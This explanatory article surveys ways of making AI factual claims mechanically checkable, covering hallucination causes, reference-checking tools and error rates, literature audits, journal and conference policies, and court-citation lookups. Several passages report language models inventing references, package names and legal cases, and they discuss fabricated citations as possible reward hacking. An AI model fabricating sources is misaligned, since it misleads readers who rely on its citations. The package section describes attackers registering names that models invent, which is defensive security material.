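# Designing AI outputs so their factual claims can be checked mechanically

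## What it means to check a factual claim by machine

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots, search assistants and the agents that compile research reports all run on language models. Their answers contain many factual claims (statements that are either true or false), often several in one sentence, and models write these claims much faster than people can check them.

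One response is to have the output include, with a claim, something a program can test. This may be an identifier (a structured code for one thing, such as the DOI of a scientific paper), a quotation copied from a named document, or a number with the address of the database field that holds it. The program can then check part of the claim, which leaves less for the reader to check. How much it can check depends on the claim and on what the program compares.

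### Why models state falsehoods fluently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to the way developers train and score models. In the main phase of training, a model learns the statistical patterns in a huge body of text. It learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow recurring patterns, but birthdays don't. If the training text gives a person's birthday once or never, the model has nothing to generalise from, but a date in the right format is still a likely continuation, so the model produces one. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, we should expect at least about a fifth of the model's answers about birthdays to be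 wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training lowers the rate, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

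Newer models abstain more readily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, lists a hallucination rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, still answers only 68 per cent of the questions correctly.

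Retrieval supplies documents to a model before it answers, so the model can draw on facts it never learned and the reader has a source to open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that every major provider now offers it. But when they tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents, 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the model, were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages. They conclude that most of these pages never existed.

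A link can work even when the page it leads to doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the facts attached to them. When the models could search more, with the limit on tool calls raised from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models now have successors, and the method may understate the scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the extraction program assigned it to every uncited sentence before it, so some claims counted as unsupported may be sentences for which the model never offered that source. A recorded claim-source link, which joins one claim to one source,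 would remove the need to guess.

### Fixed code, model judges and readers

Onweller and colleagues used ordinary code to test whether the links worked and a language model to rate whether the pages supported the facts. The first is a mechanical check, meaning that fixed code always returns the same verdict for the same input, with no judgement by a person or a model. The second is a model judge, which is easy to mistake for a mechanical check because it also runs unattended.

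*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that a language model can give different verdicts on the same input even when its settings are fixed. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts three times, with identical instructions, a fixed model version and the randomness setting at zero. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the individual outcome (a win for one side or the other, or a tie) changed on 21.2 per cent of prompts. GPT-4.1 was judging which of two answers was better, a vaguer question than whether a page states a figure, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often fact-checking verdicts would change.

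Model judges do fairly well on the narrower question of whether a source supports a claim, until the cases get hard. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six model judges reached a mean agreement of 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A human then decided the 378 cases on which the judges disagreed, and individual judges matched the human's verdict on factual support in only 43 to 67 per cent of them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports better results. Two people labelled 70 pairs of clinical claim and quotation that a DeepSeek model had already rated. They agreed with the model on 91.4 and 88.6 per cent of the pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.4 per cent). In every disagreement with the model, the person saw more support than the model had.

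Human reading is the standard for both instruments, but it is not perfectly repeatable either, since the two people differed on those six pairs.

Mechanical checks make mistakes, but they make the same ones every time, so a developer can study them. The link tester that Rao and colleagues released is 83 lines of Python. It requests the address and, if the server answers "not found", looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. If there is a copy, the tool labels the page dead, and otherwise it labels it probably invented. Because the archive is incomplete, a page that once existed but was never archived will be labelled probably invented, which is a false alarm. Sites that block automated visitors give ambiguous answers, so the tool labels those addresses unknown. When the researchers opened 600 of the unknowns in a real browser, 89 per cent were live, or blocked but accessible. The tool can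 also miss a wrong link, and misses happen easily because it passes any live page, whatever the page is about.

### Six levels of checking

To say that a source "checks out" can mean any of the following.

1. The source exists.
2. It is the source that the output names.
3. The place cited (a page, a paragraph, a data field) is the right one.
4. The wording or the figure matches.
5. The source supports the claim: read fairly, it gives sufficient reason to accept it.
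6. The claim is true.

At the first level, code resolves the identifier by looking it up in its registry and retrieving the record it stands for. At the second, it compares that record with what the output says about the source. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) uses fixed thresholds for this comparison. A reference has a major error if title similarity is below 0.90, author similarity is below 0.50, the years differ by more than one, or the identifiers conflict. By that rule, about a third of the model's references had a major error, and about a quarter did when it ran at high reasoning effort. At the third and fourth levels, code opens the document at the stated place and compares characters or numbers.

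Fixed code usually can't judge whether a source supports a claim. The claim verifier in *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, uses code to compare each reported number with the cited line of the experiment log, give or take three lines, and to look up each citation in the bibliography. A model judges whether the cited work supports the sentence, based only on the abstract. Exceptions include mathematical claims, which a proof checker can settle outright, and claims that merely restate a database field, which leave little to interpret.

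An output can fail a low level and pass a high one. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents and found that only 0.7 per cent failed to resolve. A model judge rated 15.9 per cent of the rest as pointing to the wrong paper, while a judge from another model family put the figure at 10.6 per cent. In one of these cases, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91 per cent, but the identifier it attached from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model's prose named the right trial. The claim therefore passed at levels one and six but failed at level two, where a program could have caught the error without medical knowledge by comparing the trial's name with the registry record.

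Failures at level five are harder to catch because they come in degrees. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes three major errors, in which the cited paper covers an unrelated topic, covers a related topic but never states the claim, or states the opposite. Partial support, where the claim goes further than the source, counts as a minor error. It may be the hardest for a program to detect, since every quoted word can match even when the claim is broader or stronger than the source supports.

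### Unverifiable, unverified, uncertain

"Unverifiable", "unverified" and "uncertain" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A claim is unverifiable when no available check can settle it, such as a claim about why a minister resigned when the minister never told anyone. It is unverified when no check has settled it yet, as with any census figure until somebody looks it up in the census. Uncertainty is a property of the model rather than the claim. One rough test for it, which Kalai and colleagues tried, is to ask the model the same question twice and have it abstain if the two answers conflict.

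The three vary independently. A model may give the same account of the minister's motives every time, yet give different answers about a birthday that a public register would settle. The tone of an answer is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. When asked what the letters PGGB stand for, three well-known chatbots each gave a specific expansion, and all of them were wrong.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) labels content "not applicable" if it falls outside direct factual checking, "unverified" if it is a checkable claim that the available evidence cannot resolve, and "refuted" if evidence on the same measure and period directly contradicts it. Only refuted claims count as errors, which is fair for measuring accuracy. Someone deciding what to rely on may prefer a fail-closed rule, which treats everything as unverified until it passes a check.

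### One sentence in four forms

Suppose the economy of an invented country, Maravia, grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025 as a whole, and output in the last quarter of the year was 3.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. A model confuses the two figures and writes, "Maravia's economy grew by 3.1 per cent in 2025."

Given the sentence only as bare prose, a program can pick out the country and the number but has almost nothing to compare them with. It could search for evidence, but then a person or program would have to choose the source and decide whether "grew" refers to output before or after adjusting for inflation.

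Once the sentence includes a link to the statistics office's press release, a program can fetch the page and confirm that it exists, that its title and publisher are the ones named, and that it contains "3.1". The sentence will pass all of these checks even though it is false.

In the third form the model also quotes the release: "Gross domestic product rose 3.1 per cent in the fourth quarter from a year earlier." The program finds the quotation word for word, so the output now passes at level four, and comparing characters cannot expose the mistake. Much of the value of quotation is that it saves people effort. Here a reader can see "in 2025" and "in the fourth quarter" side by side and notice the difference without opening the release.

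The fourth form replaces the quotation with a pointer, a machine-readable reference to one database record, such as Maravia's real growth for full year 2025, in per cent, from a given release. The program looks up the record, finds 2.4 and rejects 3.1. Better still, software can insert the number directly from the record, which prevents copying errors and makes the figure verifiable by construction. The verifier in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* uses similar rules. It counts a figure for or against a claim only if the company, period, metric, units and source version all match, and it never substitutes a quarterly value for an annual one.

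This form can also miss errors. If the pointer had named the fourth-quarter series, 3.1 would have matched. The check catches the confusion only if the words "in 2025" are also tied to the record's period, for instance because software writes them from that field. And if the sentence went on "thanks to tourism", the record could not confirm or refute those words. The check's coverage, meaning the share of the output's claims that it can test, would then be one out of two.

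### A proposal for "easy verification"

On 14 May 2026 Raemon, a team member and moderator of the discussion forum LessWrong, published a short post there, *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*. Raemon argues that chatbots already attach links to their answers, but opening them is tedious and people rarely do. Instead, the model should find a primary source and quote it exactly, naming the author and including enough text for the quotation to make sense. The reader could expand the quotation into the full document with one action. A cheap, fast AI would check that the quotation matches the source, and anything the model infers would be labelled as inference. The aim is for AI claims to come "bundled with a human who's responsible for them".

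The accuracy check doesn't need an AI, since fixed code can compare a transcription with its original. Raemon allows that simple scripts could do parts of the work. The post also includes instructions that make Anthropic's Claude answer in this style, though commenters pointed out that Claude's chat interface had a rule limiting quotations to fewer than 15 words. Each answer starts with a headline of under 100 characters, followed by the quotation, date, source and link. If the model finds no reliable source, it must say so. The model writes the headline itself, so even in this strict format, matching the quotation to its source does not check the headline's claim.

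One commenter objected that the scheme works only when a fact "already exists explicitly" somewhere, at a level the reader can follow. Explanations, syntheses and original reasoning have no existing sentence to quote. Raemon agreed and called such requests "most of what people want LLMs to do". In those cases, the model would retrieve its sources, write the synthesis and then check it against the sources, which would remain displayed beside the text.

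The reply keeps the convenience for readers but loses the mechanical check where it would matter most. A model must again judge whether the sources support the synthesis. Code could confirm that a summary copied both of Maravia's growth figures correctly, but someone would still have to judge whether they show an economy "gathering pace".

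## Scholarly references: checking papers against public databases

A reference to a scientific paper is a simple factual claim that a work with a given title and authors came out in a given journal and year. Publishers deposit that information in public databases, so a program can compare the claim with a record, which it can't do for a synthesis of several sources. References are therefore among the easiest claims to check at the first two levels (the source exists, and it is the one named), and researchers have run such checks on more than a hundred million of them.

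### Testing one reference

A checker starts by splitting the reference into title, authors, journal, year and any identifier. It can then test whether the identifier has the right form. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), an audit of 50 survey papers about AI, used a DOI pattern that requires "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, and then a run of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern rejects some garbled DOIs, but an invented one passes easily because a publisher can put almost anything after the slash.

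Some identifiers carry a check digit, which makes invention slightly harder. In the 13-digit ISBN printed on books, the last digit follows from the other twelve. To test 978-0-306-40615-7, multiply the first twelve digits by 1 and 3 in turn and add up the results:

(9 + 8 + 3 + 6 + 0 + 1) + 3 × (7 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 6 + 5) = 27 + 66 = 93

The last digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten. Since 93 + 7 = 100, the number passes. The rule is meant to catch typing errors, and it detects any single wrong digit. It is less reliable against invented numbers. For any first twelve digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits fits, so a number made up at random passes one time in ten. A DOI has no check digit, so only a lookup can expose an invented one that is well formed.

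Citation checkers can mistake a failed lookup for a missing record. When Jeong audited the citations of biomedical agents, the first pass overstated the number of invented identifiers more than tenfold. Registries reject requests that arrive too quickly, and the code had counted those rejections as missing records. The corrected code counts an identifier as invented only if the registry returns an empty record, and it retries requests that failed for temporary reasons.

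An identifier that resolves may still be the wrong one, as when a model cited an eye study's number for a vaccine's efficacy figure. PubMed numbers its records with plain integers, and tens of millions are in use, so an invented number often belongs to a real paper.

The program therefore has to compare the record with the reference field by field. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker that finds the closest match in Semantic Scholar, a free index of over two hundred million papers, and rates the similarity of each field from 0 to 100. It combines the ratings like this:

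score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial", and anything lower "likely hallucinated". The test used 100 references that people had already confirmed were invented, all from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The checker labelled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. Comparing author names was the most useful check. In the partial group, titles scored 94 on average when matched against a real paper and author lists scored 8, so a check of titles alone would have let most of that group through.

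The weights can still let a faulty reference pass, though. If the program can't read the author list, it substitutes the title's rating, so a reference with a perfect title, no legible authors and entirely the wrong journal scores 85 and passes. The checker is also only partly mechanical, because a language model splits the reference into fields and may split it differently on a second run.

### How often current models invent references

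*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models invented between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent of the references they supplied in experiments published between 2023 and 2025. Those experiments tested models that few people still use.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. Fixed code then searched four databases for each title, and people reviewed the candidate matches. Across all 26 models, 55.4 per cent of the responses named a paper that the search could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent, and only 31.8 per cent of their responses were correct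 in every field.

Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2 per cent of its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1 per cent of the time. Of the answers it did give, 21.3 per cent were inventions. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom declined and got every field right in 54.6 per cent of its responses, the best result in the test, compared with 48.1 per cent for GPT-5.5. The task was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the removed reference was itself a published invention, so a model had no original to recall and had to suggest another suitable paper or decline. Developers have since released successors to the strongest of these models, so the rates may have fallen again.

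Even when a response named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the author list was right only 51.7 per cent of the time. When the list was wrong, the model usually had the first author right and made up the co-authors. A checker that compares only the first author will pass such a reference.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that models invented citations less often when they were allowed to decline. This held for every type of question, including those with no correct citation to give. Access to a database probably helps more. The agents in Jeong's audit could search, and they invented fewer than 1 per cent of their identifiers. The exception was GLM-5.1, which invented about 15 per cent, mostly clinical trial numbers supplied from memory. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that when models had to choose from a list of papers in front of them,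 at most 1.2 per cent of their citations fell outside the list. Search tools that use code to reject any paper they did not retrieve almost never invent one.

A model trained with a search tool may invent more references when the tool is taken away. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on research mathematics, all offline. The newer models cited far more, and they invented more references per answer in all four pairs, several times more in three of them. The suggested explanation is that developers now reward models for citing what they find with a search tool, and the models keep citing when the tool is gone. Nobody has tested this yet, but if it is right, a model that has looked nothing up can still give an answer full of references.

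### Two audits of the published literature

Two large audits from May 2026 looked for invented references in posted or published papers. One started from each reference's identifier and the other from its title. Their headline figures are easy to misread because they use different units.

Maxim Topaz and four colleagues published their audit as a research letter in *The Lancet*. It covered 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, and the audit checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program fetched the record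 behind each number and compared it with the printed reference. If the two still disagreed after a series of filters for false alarms, the program searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference found in none of them counted as fabricated, while a real paper with the wrong number counted as an ordinary error.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the weeks up to 18 February 2026. The often-quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. Over the whole period, about 1 in 24,000 references was fabricated.

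Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post papers before peer review. They searched for references by title and ignored identifiers. The first search matched 95.1 per cent of the references. A language model then removed strings that weren't academic references, and better title extraction brought the unmatched share down to 1.54 per cent before a final search in Google Scholar.

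Some real references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any individual unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched rate was fairly steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Their total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

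Most of the growth in unmatched references came from papers with a few among many sound ones. Papers where at least half the references were unmatched became only slightly more common. Peer review removed few unmatched references. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3 per cent of their unmatched references remained.

The two audits' rates of fabricated references in PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20. Papers in the *Lancet* audit had an average of 39 references with a PubMed number, so its rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues found 27 per 10,000 references. The samples and dates differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the audit could include an invented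 reference only if a person or software had attached another paper's number to it.

A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suspected that publishers' own matching software had attached many of these numbers. The commenter also searched reference lists for "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. One of them, in a materials-science journal outside the audit's scope, had at least nine invented references with DOIs that did not resolve.

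The *Lancet* figure is therefore best treated as a minimum. Of the 4,046 references the team flagged, about 3,700 (91 per cent) were correctly flagged, and the team did not estimate how many fabricated references it had missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained to Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about how its AI-assisted screening worked.

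Zhao and colleagues' estimate assumes that ordinary failures would have stayed at their old rate. They support the link to language models by showing that fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). Their method also misses references that combine a real title with invented co-authors, because it counts them as matches. This was the most common fault in the usable references that Topaz and colleagues got from their 26 models.

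### Five checkers and 104 references

An audit of millions of papers can use a checker that makes mistakes if its error rate has been measured, but an editor with one manuscript needs to know whether a given flag is right. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free checkers on three documents containing 104 references, which they had verified by hand and classed as problematic (33) or sound (71). The rates below are calculated from their counts. Recall is the share of problematic references that the tool flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound references that it flagged.

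| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Recall | Sound references flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 97% | 36 of 71 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 94% | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 88% | 28 of 71 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 73% | 53 of 71 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 55% | 20 of 71 | 28% |

RefChecker has the highest recall in this test, but a third of the test references were problematic, and the share in real papers is far lower. Suppose 10,000 references include 40 invented ones, which is close to the arXiv rate. At 97 per cent recall, RefChecker would flag 39 of the 40. At a false-alarm rate of 51 per cent, it would also flag about 5,050 of the 9,960 real ones. Only about one flag in 130 would be right, and someone would have to check half the list by hand to find the 39. HalluCiteChecker raises fewer false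 alarms but also finds fewer invented references. It would catch 22 among some 2,800 flags, which is again about one in 130. For even half of RefChecker's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.4 per cent.

The test set was small, and 65 of its references came from one document. It had only 71 sound references, so RefChecker's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 62 per cent. The problematic group also included real papers with wrong DOIs, mismatched venues or an outdated publication status, so the recall figures do not cover invented references alone.

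RefChecker's developers got much better results when they counted only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026, *Phantom References*). They ignored differences of year or venue and ran a further web search on unresolved cases. With these changes, they usually flagged less than 1 per cent of references in papers accepted at four large computer-science conferences. If at most 100 references in 10,000 are flagged and 39 of those are invented, an editor can manage the checking. Scanning one conference cost about four US cents per paper. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security had at least two likely invented references.

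High recall is weak evidence that a checker works unless its false-alarm rate is also known. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) had two chatbots check 100 references, ten of which didn't exist. One chatbot found all ten and the other found nine, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 80 unaltered references they also flagged. False alarms can be common. In tests of another checker, CiteAudit, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 called nearly half of all legitimate citations hallucinated, according to The Decoder.

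Most false alarms have ordinary causes, such as PDF-reading software running words together or cutting identifiers short. İlter's program failed to match 939 references, and the classification attributed 78.5 per cent of these failures to garbled text. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) likewise found that most suspicious references in the computing-education literature were metadata mismatches or valid variants, though 30, in 14 papers, were invented.

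Databases are also incomplete. Books, reports and papers in smaller languages are often missing, and coverage varies by field. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, legal citations were uncheckable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. The reported rate of invented legal citations therefore depends heavily on whether a study counts uncheckable ones as real or invented.

Checkers can also raise false alarms when a paper has several versions. It may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, with a different year and sometimes a different title each time. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, which flagged seven as especially suspicious. All seven were real works, but the references had flaws such as a missing DOI, a title from another version, or the title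 "Cite Unseen" shortened to "Unseen". A program could avoid many of these alarms by treating the versions as one work, but only if the databases link them.

### Package names, which anyone can register

A paper's existence is a useful sign because a model can't make a paper exist by naming it. Existence is a less reliable sign for software packages, the shared code that programmers install by name from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews a first upload. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can create it and wait for people to install it.

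*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026 on almost 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came up in all five models. An attacker who registers any of these that is still available could therefore reach users of several companies' models at once.

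Churilov checked each package name in two ways, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, and counted it as absent only if every check agreed. If a package existed but had appeared after the model's answer, Churilov still counted its name as invented, although a plain lookup would now find it. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the other registered packages, and some may be harmless reservations.

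At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed. Finding a name in the registry therefore shows only that somebody registered it, not that the code is safe or matches what the model described. A safer rule would accept only packages from a vetted list, or at least require that a package be older than the model's answer and come from a known publisher.

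A name check can also reject a correct answer, as happened in earlier versions of Churilov's paper. In Python, the name a programmer writes in the code can differ from the name of the package that supplies it, and the earlier versions counted such names as invented. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

Invented references can end up in the databases used to check them. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. Their audit accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it would also accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

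### The rules at arXiv and ACL

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. Examples include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary. After the ban, arXiv will take these authors' papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). For some offences, arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. All co-authors who agreed to be listed share responsibility, but arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands for one member's submission.

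Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that some academics find a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence. In the same article, Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised the problem of scale. If thousands of offending manuscripts arrive each year, arXiv's staff must either judge every case and hear the appeals or pursue only a few, in which case the risk of punishment may be too small to change anyone's behaviour. The objection is serious because a ban requires incontrovertible evidence, and no checker in Badalova and Mayr's test came near the accuracy needed to ban people automatically.

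*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) linked about 300 papers at six recent language technology conferences to invented references. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, later found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks for its 2026 conference, and rejected them all. An automated system flagged the papers, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed every case by hand. ACL's statement doesn't name the system. David Jurgens, one of the four chairs who signed it, is also the author of HalRef, the tool that flagged three quarters of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. If the chairs used anything similar, the decision was defensible because of the human review.

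ACL's rule applies regardless of what the invented reference was for. Researchers disagree about whether that is fair, and they had the same dispute over published papers after the *Lancet* audit. In a commentary accompanying the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued that a journal should retract any paper with an invented reference, since authors are responsible for everything they sign. David Resnik, who works on research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the reference. Topaz agreed, and would retract the paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated but correct a paper with a single, incidental fabrication. In the audit, 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references.

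The argument for treating invented references severely is that they prove the author never opened the source. That inference weakens as checkers spread, because an author can run one before submitting, replace the references it flags, and still not have read any paper on the list.

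## Court filings: checking the case, the page and the quotation

Lawyers filing in US courts usually name the exact page that supports a point, as the courts expect, and often quote it. A reference in a scientific paper seldom shows where in the cited work the evidence is, so a program can check more of a legal citation than of a scholarly one, if it can get the text of the case.

Courts have dealt with invented citations since 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. A public database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about such material. It had about 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,203 by October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), with 1,264 from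 2026. About two thirds of the entries come from the United States, according to figures the vendor Vaquill took from the site that month. The database covers only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so the true number of filings is higher.

### The parts of a citation

One of the examples in Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) comes from a court opinion that relies on an earlier case for the rule that judges should reconcile a jury's answers if they fairly can. The citation reads:

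*Technical Res. Servs. v. Dornier Med. Sys.*, 134 F.3d 1458, 1464 (11th Cir. 1998)

The opinion begins on page 1458 of volume 134 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The quoted words appear on page 1464, and lawyers call this second page number a pincite.

| Part | In this citation | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, reporter and first page | 134 F.3d 1458 | A lookup in a case database |
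| Case name | *Technical Res. Servs. v. Dornier Med. Sys.* | Comparison with the name in the database record |
| Court and year | 11th Cir. 1998 | Comparison with the same record |
| Exact page (pincite) | 1464 | A copy of the opinion that marks the printed page breaks |
| Quotation | "[I]t is the duty of the courts to attempt to harmonize the answers" | A search for the words in the opinion |
| Proposition | Judges should reconcile a jury's answers if they fairly can | A reader or a model judge |

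Fixed code can test everything except the proposition.

### Looking up the case

The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, runs CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and offers a lookup service that anyone can build into a program. As Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* explains, the user sends up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. A tool called Eyecite picks out the case citations and standardises them, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Its developers analysed more than 50 million citations to compile the list of reporters and their abbreviations. The service then looks up each citation among the 18.1 million in CourtListener, nearly twice as many as when Lissner, in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, announced it. For each one it returns a code:

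- **200:** the citation matches a case in the database.
- **300:** it matches more than one. "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and two of those series have a case at that volume and page.
- **400:** the string looks like a citation, but the reporter isn't on the list, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- **404:** the citation is well formed, but the database has no match.
- **429:** the request contained more than 250 citations, and the service did not look this one up.

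A code of 200 shows that a case exists at that volume and page, but that case may not be the one named in the filing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The service returns the case name on record, and the user's code has to compare it with the name in the filing.

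CourtListener can return a 404 for a real case. Liu and colleagues collected 323 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations in them, or about one in ten and nearly nine per brief. Most of the missing citations use the private numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Code that treats a 429 as a missing case will add more false alarms, as happened in Jeong's first audit of biomedical citations. The service also skips statutes, law journals and short forms such as "id."

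### How often ChatGPT invents cases

Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts based on real filings that contained invented citations. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point, then checked the roughly 8,000 citations the models produced in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if its numbers belonged to a case with another name.

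The rate fell from around 25 per cent for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. This is good evidence that the problem does not shrink with every release. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check. OpenAI has since released successors to all eight models, so the figures are a poor guide to how ChatGPT performs today.

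Models do much worse when a task calls for one particular case. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models for specific citations without access to any sources, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. Much of the difference is probably because a model drafting a brief can pick cases it has seen many times in training.

### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, partly through Charlotin's database, and used real examples to define five types of error. These types happen to match the first five levels of checking: the case doesn't exist, it isn't the one named, the page is wrong, the quotation is wrong, or the case doesn't support the point.

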